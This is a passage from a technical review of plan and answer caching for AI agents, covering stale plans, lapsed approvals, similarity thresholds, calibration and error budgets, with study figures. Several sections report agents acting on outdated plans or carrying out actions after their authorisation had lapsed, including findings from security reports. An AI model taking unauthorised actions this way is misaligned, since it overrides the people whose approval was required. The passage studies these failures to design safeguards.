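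These studies tested neither protection, so it is unclear how many wrong actions either would prevent. People may also approve requests without reading them. Weber and Taneja raise this concern about reviewers who approve new scripts and propose tracking how long they take, how often they reject a script and whether they open the evidence. If reviewers spend only seconds on each approval, never open the evidence and reject nothing for three months, the agent would stop letting new scripts through the automatic checks for that kind of task.

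## Plans that have gone out of date

A stored plan can match a new request exactly and still be wrong because conditions have changed since the agent made it. In the shop where refunds above $100 need a manager's approval, a customer asks for an $80 refund on Monday. The agent checks that the item has come back, pays the refund and stores those two steps as a template. On Tuesday the shop lowers the limit to $50. On Wednesday another customer asks for an $80 refund in the same words, and the agent follows the template and pays without the approval the shop now requires.

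Comparing the two requests cannot reveal this error. The agent has to check the current refund rules.

### Stale answers, stale plans and stale inputs

Wednesday's refund went wrong because the plan was stale. A cached response would also be stale if it still gave the refund limit as "$100" that day.

An agent can also go wrong by running a sound plan on old data. Suppose the limit had stayed at $100, but the agent keeps the results of its tool calls for a day to save time. In the first step, it reads yesterday's warehouse record and finds no returned item, so it refuses a refund for a parcel that arrived this morning.

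These errors need different fixes. Fetching new data corrects the stale answer and the stale warehouse record, but it does not add the missing approval step to Wednesday's plan. Making a new plan adds that step, but the agent can still read yesterday's warehouse record when it follows the new plan. Storing plan templates instead of answers therefore solves only part of the problem.

### Sorting requests by how they depend on time

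In May 2026, Merchant and colleagues tested a cache that takes time into account, using questions about industrial equipment from the AssetOpsBench benchmark. The cache stores finished answers rather than plans, so the results do not directly measure how often an agent would reuse a stale plan.

Before searching the cache, a set of text patterns sorts each question into one of four groups.

| Kind of question | Example | What the cache does |
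|---|---|---|
| Live | Chiller 6's temperature right now | Leaves the question to the agent |
| Timeless | Failures that a sensor can detect | Looks for a similar stored question |
| Relative date | Yesterday's readings | Works out the dates, then treats them as fixed |
| Fixed date | Readings from 2020-12-01 to 2020-12-07 | Looks for a similar question with compatible dates |

The cache converts relative dates to calendar dates before it stores anything. If someone asks for yesterday's readings on 10 March, the cache stores the answer under 9 March. The same question on 11 March is about 10 March, so the old answer no longer matches.

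For each question that passes this stage, the cache retrieves up to five stored questions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.75. A small model called a reranker then scores how well each one matches the new question, and the cache reuses an answer only if the score is at least 0.92.

Merchant and colleagues stored the answers to 20 questions and then ran 80 requests. Of these, 48 reworded a stored question and should have been hits, and 32 came from other questions and should have been misses. The cache had a precision of 0.75, a recall of 0.5625 and a specificity (the share of requests needing fresh work that got it) of 0.7188. These figures imply that 27 of the 48 reworded requests hit the cache, as did 9 of the 32 that should have missed.

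| | Should be a hit | Should be a miss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache returns a stored answer | 27 | 9 | 36 |
| Agent works afresh | 21 | 23 | 44 |
| Total | 48 | 32 | 80 |

A quarter of the hits were wrong, and the cache served 9 of the 32 requests that needed fresh work. In a separate run of 50 requests, 6 of 18 hits were wrong.

The scoring only records whether a request reworded one of the 20 stored questions, so it would count a hit as right even if the cache returned the answer to a different stored question. The cache also stores new answers as it runs, so if several of the 32 requests reworded the same new question, some of the nine hits scored as wrong may have been correct.

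Most of the remaining errors came from changed asset or sensor names, like the earlier pair about Chiller 6 and Chiller 9. In one case, a user asked for tonnage readings from both chillers in the first week of December 2020. The cache returned a different measurement, for Chiller 6 only, from June 2020. The reranker had scored this match at 0.97, but some genuine rewordings as low as 0.5 and others up to 0.95.

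The dates should have prevented that match, but the text patterns did not recognize "June 2020". The cache therefore treated questions with such dates as timeless and had no pair of dates to compare. A better date parser would probably have blocked this hit, but it would not block a hit where only the chiller changed.

However, sorting by wording would not have caught Wednesday's refund, because nothing in "refund my $80 order" shows that the right steps depend on a rule the shop changed on Tuesday.

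### When the memory is current but the plan is not

An agent may know about a change and still follow the old plan. Chen, Wang and Brinton (2026), in *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans*, describe a planner that stores a plan to ship an order, based on version 3 of the customer's requirements. The customer then cancels, which creates version 4. Another agent retrieves the latest plan and the latest requirements, and ships the order anyway. A check that the agent's memory is up to date passes, because both records are the newest of their kind.

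Their remedy, PlanFence, compares three versions of each fact *x* that matters to an action *a*:

- F(*x*) is the version the planner used.
- C(*x*) is the version the acting agent now holds.
- H(*x*) is the newest version, held by the agent responsible for that fact.

The agent's memory is current if C(*x*) = H(*x*) for every relevant fact, and its plan is current if F(*x*) = H(*x*). In the shipping example, F is 3 while C and H are both 4, so the memory is current and the plan is not. PlanFence allows the action only if

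F(*x*) = C(*x*) = H(*x*)

for every fact that the developer has listed for that action.

When the application stores a plan, it attaches links that record the exact version of each fact the planner received. The developer chooses which actions need protection, such as shipping an order. Just before one of these actions, PlanFence follows the links back from the plan, through any records in between, and looks up the newest version of each fact. If a version differs from the recorded one, PlanFence gets the current version and requests a new plan, which it checks in the same way. If the new plan also fails the check, or a record is missing, PlanFence blocks the action.

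Chen and colleagues first ran 30 workflows without any check. Only 3 of the 30 acting agents had an old copy of the requirements, but 28 of the plans relied on the old version. In 15 runs, the agent had the new requirements and still took the wrong action. Chen and colleagues defined this measure after seeing the runs, so they treat the result as a reason for further tests.

One of those tests shows why the links matter. Chen and colleagues tested S-Bus, an existing checker that logs what an agent reads during a session. S-Bus detected all 30 changes when one session covered both planning and acting. It detected none when a second agent inherited the plan, because that agent's log did not include what the planner had read. When S-Bus was given the versions the plan was based on, it again detected all 30.

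Chen and colleagues then ran 30 live workflows with five agents each and changed a requirement after the planning stage. PlanFence completed all 30 correctly, as did a system that kept every plan's history in one central store. Agents that only refreshed their memory took the wrong action every time, but the comparison was weak because they refreshed it after choosing the action. In a fairer version, they refreshed it first and chose the right action in 28 of 30 runs, but they completed none of the tasks because a later agent with old information undid the action.

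The check took between 143 and 237 milliseconds per action over a simulated mobile network, regardless of how often the facts changed. Announcing each change to every agent took 52 milliseconds per action when changes were rare and 1,196 milliseconds when they were frequent. Announcements were as fast as the check or faster when facts changed no more than about once per action. Company rules change far less often than that, so announcing changes might be faster for many plan caches.

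PlanFence cannot detect a change in a fact that the developer did not list. A plan based on current facts can also still be bad. In a control test where nothing changed, 2 of 30 decisions were wrong. A fact can also change between the check and the action, which happened once in the live tests. When relevant facts changed twice a second and making a new plan took two seconds, PlanFence blocked all 30 attempts.

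Chen and colleagues used a single family of models to test plans that one agent passed to another within a task. They did not test templates reused for later requests, but the two situations are similar because in both, the agent following the plan has not seen what the planner saw. If Monday's refund template had included a link to the refund policy, the agent using it on Wednesday would have found that the policy had changed.

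A template should link only to the facts that shaped its steps. If it also linked to one customer's order from Monday, any later change to that order would make the template look stale for every other customer. Merchant and colleagues point out that Agentic Plan Caching does not handle changes over time.

### Expiry times and staleness scores

The simplest protection against stale plans is an expiry time, after which the cache discards an entry. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* compares several expiry rules for cached web answers. One sets a lifetime for each class of question, another adjusts the lifetime to how often the websites change, and a third halves it when the question contains a time word. The study counts a hit as stale if the source page's content has changed since the cache stored the answer. This can overstate staleness,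 because a page can change without affecting the answer.

A shorter expiry time means fewer stale plans but more unnecessary planning. Suppose the rule behind a plan changes at random, once every 30 days on average, and the cache keeps each plan for a day. If requests arrive evenly through the day, about 1.6% of them get a stale plan. But about 97% of the plans the cache discards are still correct. A one-hour limit would cut the stale share to about 0.07%, but the agent might have to plan up to 24 times as often.

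Expiry works better as a backup to a more direct check. Merchant and colleagues' agent caches a list of its available tools, which saves about two seconds per question. The cache key includes the last-modified times of the tools' code and the project's settings, so the agent builds a new list when either changes. The list also expires after 24 hours, in case the key misses a change. A plan cache could use a similar key to detect a renamed tool, but it would not detect a change to a refund policy stored elsewhere.

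Another option is to measure how much the situation has changed since the agent made the plan. Zheng, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Reflex First, Reflect Later*, do this for simulated agents that rescue objects from fires, floods and high winds. The stored plan is an ordered list of objects to fetch. For a plan made at time *τ*, the staleness score at time *t* is

Stale(*t*, *τ*) = λ₁*T* + λ₂*A* + λ₃*O* + λ₄*H*.

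Here *T* measures the time that has passed, and *A* measures how far the agent has moved. *O* is the share of objects that have moved, appeared, disappeared or been rescued, with valuable objects counting for more. *H* measures changes in the hazard, such as the spread of a fire, and the λs are weights. When the score reaches 0.6, the agent discards the plan and makes a new one.

With stored plans, the agent rescued 40% of the objects' value on average, compared with 25% for the best ordinary LLM agent. Much of that gain may come from speed, because the hazard kept spreading while the other agents waited for a model's decision. Zheng and colleagues did not test the score separately, so its contribution is unknown.

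A score like this is better at detecting gradual change than a single decisive change. If the four weights were equal and summed to 1, a complete change in one term would raise the score only to 0.25, well below the threshold. An office agent that combined its signals this way might ignore a withdrawn approval because everything else had stayed the same. The score can also rise because time has passed, even when nothing relevant has changed.

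### Tracking what a task has read

*Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2027) proposes recording everything a task reads and writes, including files, database records and tool results. A stored result then remains valid as long as nothing the task read has changed. This approach would collect the relevant facts automatically from the agent's tool calls, whereas PlanFence depends on a developer to list them.

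Mraz and colleagues have not built the full system, but an example from Django, a widely used web framework, shows why it might help. One agent deletes an attribute from a central component, and a second agent later writes code that still uses that attribute. Both finish without an error, and the conflict appears only when the final tests fail. Putting the tasks in the right order does not prevent this, because the plan does not record that the second task depends on the attribute.

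A task can also depend on something it did not find. If an agent searches the code for uses of a function, finds none and deletes the function, its decision becomes wrong as soon as another agent adds a use. To catch this, the record has to include the search as well as the files it returned.

Mraz and colleagues leave open how detailed the record should be. If it tracks whole files, an edit to a comment could make a plan that still works look out of date. Tracking individual functions would avoid some of these false alarms but take more work.

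### Old tool results in a sound plan

*TwinHash* (Yun, Min and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when agents reuse tool results without enough information about where those results came from. TwinHash caches tool results, among other things, but not plans, so its errors mostly involve stale or misplaced inputs.

When the cache shared the results of file-reading commands between different code repositories, all 126 hits were wrong because identical commands referred to different files. A stored plan that begins "read the settings file" could be right for both repositories, but the stored contents of that file would be right for only one. Stored results also went out of date. Of 103 reads that agents repeated after a write, 22 gave a different result the second time.

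TwinHash gives each resource, such as a file or a database record, a counter that goes up whenever the resource changes. The counter is part of the cache key, so an old result no longer matches after a change.

Yun and colleagues tested this by replaying recorded work while other users or programs changed the same data. When outside changes were not tracked, up to 66% of database hits and 93% of file hits were stale. With the counters, no hits were stale as long as notice of each change arrived before the next read. Data changed very often in these replays (in one, an outside program altered a database row after about half of all statements), so the percentages are closer to a worst case than to typical rates.

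More detailed tracking helped some lookups and hurt others. Using a separate counter for each resource, instead of one for the whole session, raised the hit rate for product lookups from 58% to 79%. But the hit rate for looking up a user's ID fell from 55% to 28%, because that lookup searched an entire table, and a change to any record in the table made the stored result unusable.

Counters do not work for sources that don't signal when they change. Over 65 days, 28.6% of web searches returned different results, but 97% of searches repeated within a single task returned the same results. TwinHash therefore reuses web results only within a task, which works like a short expiry time.

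### Whether models notice a change

This machinery might be unnecessary if the model reliably noticed changes itself. *STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 227 tasks in which a change partway through breaks the original plan. For example, an agent has to buy the cheapest flight, but prices change before it pays. In some tasks, the change makes the goal impossible, and the agent has to recognise this and tell the user.

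The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 35.39% of the tasks. Hui and colleagues gave three models eight attempts at each task and counted a task as completed if any attempt succeeded. Even then, the best of the three completed less than 50%. These models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and current ones may do considerably better.

One of the main causes of failure was what Hui and colleagues call stale-state execution, in which the agent keeps following its old plan after the situation has changed. In one case, an agent repeatedly tried a blocked route instead of checking which routes were open. In other cases, the agent noticed a problem but misread its cause, or changed its plan without checking that the new one worked.

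The agents in this test had made their own plans and could revise them at any time. A small planner following a stored template may be even less likely to notice a change. But training seems to help. Hui and colleagues trained a small model on examples edited to show an agent finding the cause of a failure, checking the new situation and verifying the result. This and further training by trial and error raised the model's score from 10.57% to 27.17%.

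Telling the model about a change also helps. *TRAP* (Zhi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents genuine tool results that no longer applied. In a test with GPT-5.5, changing the situation without telling the agent made no difference to how often it acted wrongly. A notice that the authorisation had been withdrawn prevented most of the errors, but labels showing a result's age helped only when the result was very old. Software that compared the result's version with the current state blocked all the wrong actions.

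### Approvals that no longer apply

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, found the same pattern with approvals. Five models carried out tasks in which an approval could lapse before the final step, with the authorisation rule stated in their instructions. When notice of the lapse arrived in time, the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models avoided nearly all unauthorised actions, while Qwen and Gemma avoided fewer. Without notice, all five mostly went ahead, even when they could have looked up the change.

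This also happens in real products. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security reports about flaws in three agent products, all since fixed. In five of them, an approval stayed in force after the facts behind it had changed, for example after someone rewrote a script that the user had approved. In the other 12, nothing had changed, but the approval did not cover what the agent did.

A tool can also change while keeping its name. *Matoi* (2026) gives the example of an operation for resolving support cases, which issues a refund, retrieves a document and sends a notification. A later update to its settings makes it export data as well. A stored plan that calls this operation would look the same, but running it would now export data without approval. Discarding every approval after any update would prevent this, but it would also require repeating checks after changes that do not matter.

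Few researchers have studied how permissions go out of date. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that only 72 of 435 works on persistent agents deal with authority. It warns that an agent can keep a permission long after the user's consent has lapsed, and that there is usually nothing in place to detect this.

The safest rule for a plan cache is to store the step that asks for approval, never the approval itself. The agent then has to check when it acts that the approval is still valid. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) compares checking authority once with checking it again before each sensitive operation. The single check stopped none of the 112 scripted operations whose authority was out of date. The repeated check stopped all of them and let all 32 legitimate operations through. The test did not involve a model making its own plans for payments.

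Even a repeated check can fail if it tests each condition separately. Santos-Grueiro describes a support ticket with an approval for a change at version 7. The ticket then moves to version 8. A second approval covers that version, but its owner later withdraws it. A check that tests the conditions separately would use the first approval as evidence that an approval is still in force, and the second as evidence that the ticket is at the approved version. It would allow the change, although no valid approval covers version 8.

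Santos-Grueiro's system therefore requires a single approval that meets every condition. The service that makes the change also verifies the approval in the same operation, which closes the gap that PlanFence leaves between check and action. In a test with coding agents, a service that checked only the state of the code published all 12 changes whose approval had been withdrawn, while the protected service published none. After 11 of the 12 refusals, the agents published to a test site instead, which their instructions allowed and for which they had separate approval.

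## Thresholds that limit the rate of wrong reuse

A cache will probably return some wrong matches whatever threshold the developer sets. The developer can first decide how many to tolerate, then use labelled requests, for which somebody already knows the right plan or answer, to find a threshold that stays within that limit.

### Letting the classifier abstain

The classifier in Basu's W5H2 cache gives each key it picks a confidence score between 0 and 1. If the score is below the threshold, the classifier abstains and the agent makes a new plan. Basu tested a range of thresholds on the eight MASSIVE classes and on 280 realistic agent requests in 20 classes.

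| Requests | Threshold | Coverage | Share of hits that are wrong | Share of all requests served wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASSIVE | 0 | 100% | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| MASSIVE | 0.25 | 88.0% | 4.6% | 4.1% |
| MASSIVE | 0.35 | 58.5% | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| MASSIVE | 0.60 | 3.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Realistic | 0 | 100% | 44.3% | 44.3% |
| Realistic | 0.15 | 42.5% | 30.3% | 12.9% |
| Realistic | 0.20 | 16.4% | 15.2% | 2.5% |
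| Realistic | 0.30 | 3.2% | 0% | 0% |

Abstention works well on MASSIVE, where giving up 12% of the hits cuts the false-hit rate from 7.6% to 4.6%. On the realistic requests, giving up five in six hits still leaves a false-hit rate of 15.2%, which is far too high for an agent that sends messages or spends money.

The zero in the last row is based on only nine hits. A cache that gets 28% of its hits wrong would still get nine in a row right about one time in 20.

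A better classifier helps more than a stricter threshold. With Basu's larger MASSIVE classifier and a threshold of 0.85, coverage was 97.9% and 1.8% of hits were wrong. But that classifier needed thousands of labelled requests, which few developers have for their own agent.

### What a confidence score means

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches the classifier's real accuracy, so that the classifier gets about 90% of the requests it scores at 0.9 right. To measure this, Basu sorted requests into 15 bins by score and averaged the gap between score and accuracy:

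ECE = Σ (n_b / n) |acc_b − conf_b|.

Here ECE is the expected calibration error, n_b is the number of requests in bin *b*, acc_b is the share of them that the classifier got right, and conf_b is their average score.

The ECE on MASSIVE was 0.515. Most scores must have been far too low, because the classifier got 92.4% of requests right but only 3.4% of requests scored 0.60 or more. Basu blames overconfidence, meaning scores that are too high, but that can account for at most 0.076 of the ECE, since accuracy was 0.924 and no score can exceed 1.

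The usual remedy is temperature scaling. A classifier produces a raw number z_i for each class and converts these into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides them all by the same number *T*:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

A *T* below 1 raises the top probability and a *T* above 1 lowers it. Basu chose *T* on separate data, which cut the calibration error from 0.515 to 0.040 on MASSIVE and from 0.423 to 0.077 on the realistic requests. (The reported *T* for MASSIVE is 10, which would lower the scores further under this formula, so Basu's software may multiply by *T* instead.)

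Temperature scaling changes the scores much more than their order, so it does little to help a cache separate right matches from wrong ones. Baral and colleagues also distinguish how well a score is calibrated from how well it works with a threshold, since either can be good when the other is bad.

Calibration helps a developer weigh the consequences of an error. But in the earlier ticket example, reuse is worthwhile only if the agent is at least 99.9% sure, so an average calibration error of four percentage points is much too large for that decision.

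### Allowing for a small sample

A threshold that looks safe on a few hundred requests may look safe only by chance. Basu therefore adds a safety margin using risk-controlling prediction sets. The developer chooses α, the highest tolerable error rate, and δ, the highest tolerable chance that the true error rate exceeds α.

The software takes *n* labelled requests that played no part in training. For each of *K* candidate thresholds τ, it computes R̂(τ), the share of those *n* requests that the cache would serve wrongly. It then picks the lowest threshold for which

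R̂(τ) + C ≤ α, where C = √(ln(K/δ) / (2n)).

*C*, the Hoeffding correction, shrinks as the sample grows. It rises with *K* because the more thresholds the software tries, the more likely one is to look good by luck.

With *K* = 100 and δ = 0.10, ln(*K*/δ) is about 6.91. Basu had 134 labelled examples for the realistic requests, so *C* = √(6.91/268), or about 0.16. No threshold can meet a limit of α = 0.10 with this *C*, even one that produced no errors in the sample. MASSIVE had 549 examples, so *C* is about 0.08, and a threshold meets the same limit if the cache wrongly serves no more than about 2% of them. This gave a coverage of 73.8%.

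Testing the thresholds in order removes the penalty for trying many, so the formula no longer includes *K*. The software starts with the strictest threshold and stops at the first one that fails. For MASSIVE, the correction falls to 0.046 and coverage rises to 94.0%. For the realistic requests, the correction falls to 0.093, which allows no errors among the 134 examples, and coverage is 3.4%.

Even with no threshold, the classifier was wrong on only 7.6% of MASSIVE requests, already within the 10% limit, so the 94.0% is less impressive than it looks. When Basu lowered the limit to 2%, only one of the methods produced a usable threshold, and its coverage was 6.0%.

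Hoeffding's formula also requires more examples than necessary here because it doesn't account for each request being either right or wrong. *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (Basu, 2026) compares it with tighter methods, including an exact calculation for yes-or-no outcomes. By that calculation, eight wrong hits among the 134 examples would still be acceptable at α = 0.10. To establish an error rate below 1% with δ = 0.10, a developer would need about 11,500 examples without an error under Hoeffding's formula with ordered testing, but only 230 under the exact calculation.

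Another way to cope with a small sample is to use data from a larger one. Basu used the error pattern on MASSIVE as a starting guess for the realistic requests, then adjusted it with the 134 examples. At α = 0.10, coverage rose from 3.4% to 14.4% in the first study and to 18.5% in the second, which used a refined method.

### What the limit covers

Basu's α limits the overall error rate. It limits the false-hit rate only indirectly, to at most α divided by the coverage.

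| Requests | Limit α | Coverage | Highest false-hit rate allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASSIVE | 10% | 94.0% | 11% |
| MASSIVE | 2% | 6.0% | 33% |
| Realistic | 10% | 18.5% | 54% |
| Realistic | 10% | 14.4% | 69% |
| Realistic | 10% | 3.4% | 100% |

At 14.4% coverage, more than two-thirds of hits could be wrong without exceeding the limit. If a cache serves fewer than 10% of requests, the limit gives no protection, because even a cache whose hits are all wrong would stay within it. The measured false-hit rate at the threshold that gave 14.4% coverage was much lower, about 15% of 46 hits, but the guarantee does not cover that rate.

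In the second study, Basu proposes letting a cached procedure run without a language model's supervision once its error bound is low enough, but a cache could pass that test just by serving few requests.

A developer who cares about what happens after a hit needs to limit the false-hit rate itself. Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2025), in *LEC*, give a rule for doing so, which they tested on question answering, not on caches. If a threshold accepts *k* labelled examples and *e* of them are wrong, it passes when

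e − αk ≤ −1, which is the same as e + 1 ≤ αk.

The software uses the loosest threshold that passes, and abstains on everything if none does. Basu's threshold of 0.20 on the realistic requests gave 46 hits, 7 of them wrong, so it would pass only if α were at least 8/46, or 17%. For a false-hit rate of 0.1%, the developer would need at least 1,000 labelled hits with no errors. The guarantee holds on average over many possible samples, so an unlucky sample can still produce a threshold that is too loose.

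Even a limit on the false-hit rate applies only to an average, so a cache could meet it while getting most of its few deletion requests wrong. Separate limits for dangerous actions would fix this, but each would need its own labelled examples, and an agent that rarely deletes anything may never collect 1,000 of them. For such actions, it is simpler to make a new plan every time.

### A separate decision for each stored entry

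The methods above use one similarity threshold for the whole cache. *vCache* (Schroeder, Desai and colleagues, 2025) describes a response cache that learns a separate threshold for each stored request from experience. The developer sets only a limit on the error rate, again called α here.

When a request arrives, vCache finds the most similar stored request and computes the similarity *s*. It then estimates the probability that the stored answer is right, using an S-shaped curve fitted to that entry's past results:

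p(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ(s − t))).

The value *t* is the similarity at which the stored answer is right half the time, and γ sets how steeply the curve rises. vCache uses a pessimistic value of *t* because a few results are not enough to estimate the curve precisely.

vCache then decides at random whether to reuse the answer. The probability that it calls the language model instead is at least

1 − α / (1 − p),

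or zero if that is negative. After each call to the model, vCache compares the new answer with the stored one and records whether they match. If they differ, it also stores the new request and answer as a separate entry.

Suppose α is 2%. If the stored answer is 98% likely to be right, vCache always reuses it. At 90%, it reuses the answer one time in five, so a wrong answer reaches the user in 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%, of such cases. At 50%, it reuses the answer one time in 25, so a wrong answer again reaches the user in 2% of cases.

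vCache sometimes reuses an answer that it estimates is as likely to be wrong as right, while still keeping the overall error rate within the limit. This may be acceptable for a web search, but canceling a subscription at those odds is a bad decision, even if it happens rarely. A plan cache could use the same curves but refuse any match whose estimated probability of being correct is below a fixed minimum.

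Schroeder and colleagues tested vCache on 60,000 chatbot prompts, many of them paraphrases. The last column below is the error rate divided by the hit rate.

| Method | Hit rate | Overall error rate | False-hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold, 0.99 | 37% | 2.5% | 6.8% |
| Fixed threshold, 0.98 | 53% | 4.1% | 7.7% |
| One learned threshold for all entries, 2% limit | 14% | 1.3% | 9.3% |
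| vCache, 2% limit | 41% | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| vCache, 5% limit | 54% | 2.0% | 3.7% |
| vCache's curves without the pessimistic margin | 68% | 2.1% | 3.1% |

Learning a rule for each entry clearly helped, since vCache with a 2% limit served more requests from the cache than the fixed threshold of 0.99 and made a fifth as many errors. The pessimistic margin substantially reduces reuse. vCache served 54% of requests with the margin, and using the same curves without it raised that to 68% at about the same error rate, but with no guarantee.

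The guarantee assumes that requests are drawn independently from an unchanging mix and that the S-shaped curve is accurate for every entry. Schroeder and colleagues checked the curve's shape on the two entries with the most results in one run, which had only 42 and 33 results. Most entries have far fewer, so there is little evidence that the curve fits them.

vCache also counts an answer as correct if it matches what the language model would have said. If the model is wrong, a faithful copy of its mistake counts as a success. Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Many Steps into One*, tested a vCache-style cache on questions that required several steps of reasoning. With a 2% limit, it got 37.7% of questions right, almost exactly the 37.9% that the model got without a cache.

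### Spending an error budget

vCache usually makes far fewer errors than its limit allows. On three streams of requests, Cui, Ma and Tang (2026), in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, found that it used only 12% to 55% of the permitted errors. One reason is a lack of evidence: vCache reused nothing from an entry until that entry had four recorded results, and between 33% and 64% of its decisions involved entries with fewer.

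Their own response cache, Surplus, treats the limit as a budget for the whole stream of requests. It works as follows:

1. Surplus groups paraphrases that share an answer, so a new entry can use the results of similar ones. It combines these results into a risk score for each request.
2. It sorts requests into 48 bins by risk and serves those in the safest bins. Every 100 decisions, it estimates how many errors the open bins are causing and opens or closes bins to stay within 75% of the budget.
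3. It sends a random 20% of the requests in open bins to the language model anyway, to check whether the stored answer would have been right. These audits count as misses.
4. Every other miss also shows whether the nearest stored answer was right, at no extra model cost, so Surplus keeps learning about the bins it has closed.
5. A ledger compares the estimated errors so far with the budget so far. If errors run ahead, Surplus closes bins.

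The audits make the ledger fairly robust. With a 20% audit rate, each error found in an audit implies about four that reached users. Cui and colleagues prove that this estimate is right on average, whatever order the requests arrive in. The proof does not guarantee that Surplus stays within budget, because the estimate can be off in any one run and Surplus reacts only after errors have occurred.

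They tested it on five streams of 27,500 to 120,000 requests, three shuffled and two whose content shifted over time. The results below are for a budget of 1% of all requests. The last two columns show errors divided by hits.

| Stream | Hit rate, vCache | Hit rate, Surplus | False-hit rate, vCache | False-hit rate, Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot prompts | 16.4% | 25.5% | 0.7% | 2.0% |
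| Classification prompts | 17.4% | 25.5% | 2.9% | 2.5% |
| Web searches | 3.5% | 6.9% | 11.8% | 9.6% |
| Classification prompts, sorted by class | 38.9% | 36.4% | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| Mixed prompts | 7.6% | 9.5% | 5.4% | 6.7% |

Surplus never used more than 84% of its budget in any run at budgets of 0.5%, 1% and 2%. vCache exceeded the budget in one of the 15 combinations of stream and budget, by 43% in its worst run. At the 1% budget, Surplus also had a higher hit rate than vCache on four of the five streams.

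On the web searches, however, about one hit in ten was wrong with either cache, even though errors stayed below 1% of all requests. An operator who saw only "error rate below 1%" could easily assume that 99% of reused answers were right.

Making fewer errors than the budget allows can be worth the lost cache hits. On the chatbot prompts, Surplus served about nine more requests per hundred from the cache than vCache did and made about 0.4 more errors, or one extra error for every 23 extra hits. If each hit saved a seven-cent plan, those 23 hits would save $1.61. An agent whose errors each cost more than that would lose money on the extra hits.

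### When requests or facts change

A threshold set on last month's requests can fail when people start asking for different things. Suppose an agent mostly checked email while its developer collected labels, and the company then starts using it for expense claims. The old labels are little evidence of how often it confuses submitting a claim with approving one.

Cui and colleagues sorted a stream of requests by class, set one threshold on the first tenth, and kept it fixed for the rest. Although the limit was 1%, the cache served between 11.4% and 12.5% of all requests wrongly. Surplus stayed within the limit on the same stream. When they removed both its ledger and the free labels it gets from cache misses, it exceeded the limit by up to 23%, but removing either one alone did not have this effect.

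The error rate can rise even if people keep making the same kinds of requests. In Schroeder and colleagues' tests, the error rate at a fixed threshold rose as the cache filled. At a threshold of 0.99, it had reached 1.7% after 150,000 web searches.

One defence against a possible rise in the error rate is to add a fixed allowance to the correction, as Basu's second study does. An allowance of 0.01, for example, covers a rise of one percentage point. But on MASSIVE with 549 examples, the Hoeffding correction is already 0.08, so an allowance of 0.05 would bring the total to 0.13, and no threshold would pass a 10% limit.

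Checking for changes as they happen takes fewer resources. Xin and Abouelseoud found that, over several years of customer-support traffic, the overall share of correct matches drifted enough to make training on past labels harmful. A simple statistical test on the incoming labels detected the drift.

Zhou and colleagues apply the same idea to each stored item separately, including stored plans. At first, the agent reasons through each request as usual while the software checks what answer the stored item would have produced. The agent starts to rely on the item once there is strong evidence that it is at least as useful as fresh reasoning. If the item later begins to fail, the agent stops using it, and a replacement has to be tested from the beginning.

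In one example, a stored item was treated as reliable after 33 checked answers. An edit to the underlying facts then cut its accuracy from 100% to 37%, and the software raised an alarm on the fourth check. Two simpler schemes, which add a point for each success and subtract one for each failure, never dropped the item because the points it had gained while accurate kept it in use long after the edit. It gave 2,427 outdated answers under those schemes and 29 under the alarm. Zhou and colleagues calculate that if the failure rate rises from 5% to 25%, one failure should count as much as about seven successes.

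They also tested stored plans that look up current facts each time they run. When the agent trusted these plans immediately, it gave 95 outdated answers per 10,000 questions. When each plan had to earn trust first, that fell to 16, and accuracy rose from 63.9% to 66.8%. But this lost more than half of the savings in model calls. The average question needed 3.26 calls without memory, 1.45 with immediate trust and 2.46 with earned trust.

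Under this scheme, a frequently used plan quickly gets enough checks to be trusted, but a rarely used plan may go out of date first. The scheme also needs an exact way to tell whether an answer is right. These questions had one because the software could look up the answer in a database.

Most agents have much less data than any of these tests. Surplus's estimates give most weight to the latest 3,000 decisions, which would span about two months at 50 requests a day, the rate Basu assumes for one user. If 10% of those requests qualified for reuse, Surplus would audit about 60 of those 300. A developer could learn faster by pooling requests from many users, if the same plan is right for all of them.

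### Labels for plans are harder to get

All these methods require a way to check whether a stored item was right. For short answers, software can compare the old and new answers as strings. For longer ones, vCache uses a language model to judge whether the two answers are equivalent. The model can do this after the user has received a reply.

The choice of judge strongly affects how many requests the cache serves. When Cui and colleagues replaced a small judge model with a larger, stricter one on the chatbot prompts, vCache and Surplus served 44% to 62% as many requests from the cache as before. Both stayed within the 1% error limit under either judge, but what counted as an error depended on the judge.

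Human checks of benchmark labels don't show a consistent bias either. Xin and Abouelseoud found that label errors made caches look worse than they were. Cui and colleagues found that labels for web searches were more lenient than human reviewers, which would make a cache look better than it is.

Two plans are harder to compare than two answers, because different steps can have the same result. A stored plan for emailing Alice might look up her address in the contacts, while a new plan might take it from her last message. A strict comparison would label the stored plan wrong. The models that Weber and Taneja tested often worded their database queries differently when asked the same question again, so a cache that compared plans by their text would record many good plans as failures and rarely reuse them.

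A looser comparison can instead accept wrong plans. Weber and Taneja's check ignores the values passed to each tool, so it would accept a plan that writes to the wrong Alice.

For a task that only reads data, the agent can run both plans and compare the results. It can't do this when a plan takes an action, such as cancelling a subscription, because it needs to know whether the plan is right before running it. A developer could run both plans on a simulated copy of the account and compare the final states, but would have to build and maintain that copy.

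The label should also cover the whole run, since a good plan can still fail when a tool returns the wrong document. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) does this for risk control in agents by treating the full sequence of retrieval, tool use and final answer as one example, instead of judging the final answer alone.

Mistakes in the labels limit how low an error rate a developer can verify. If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of good plans at random, a perfect cache will appear to have a false-hit rate of 5%. The developer then couldn't use that judge to check a limit of one wrong booking in a thousand, however many requests they collected.

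## Checking a stored plan with a second model

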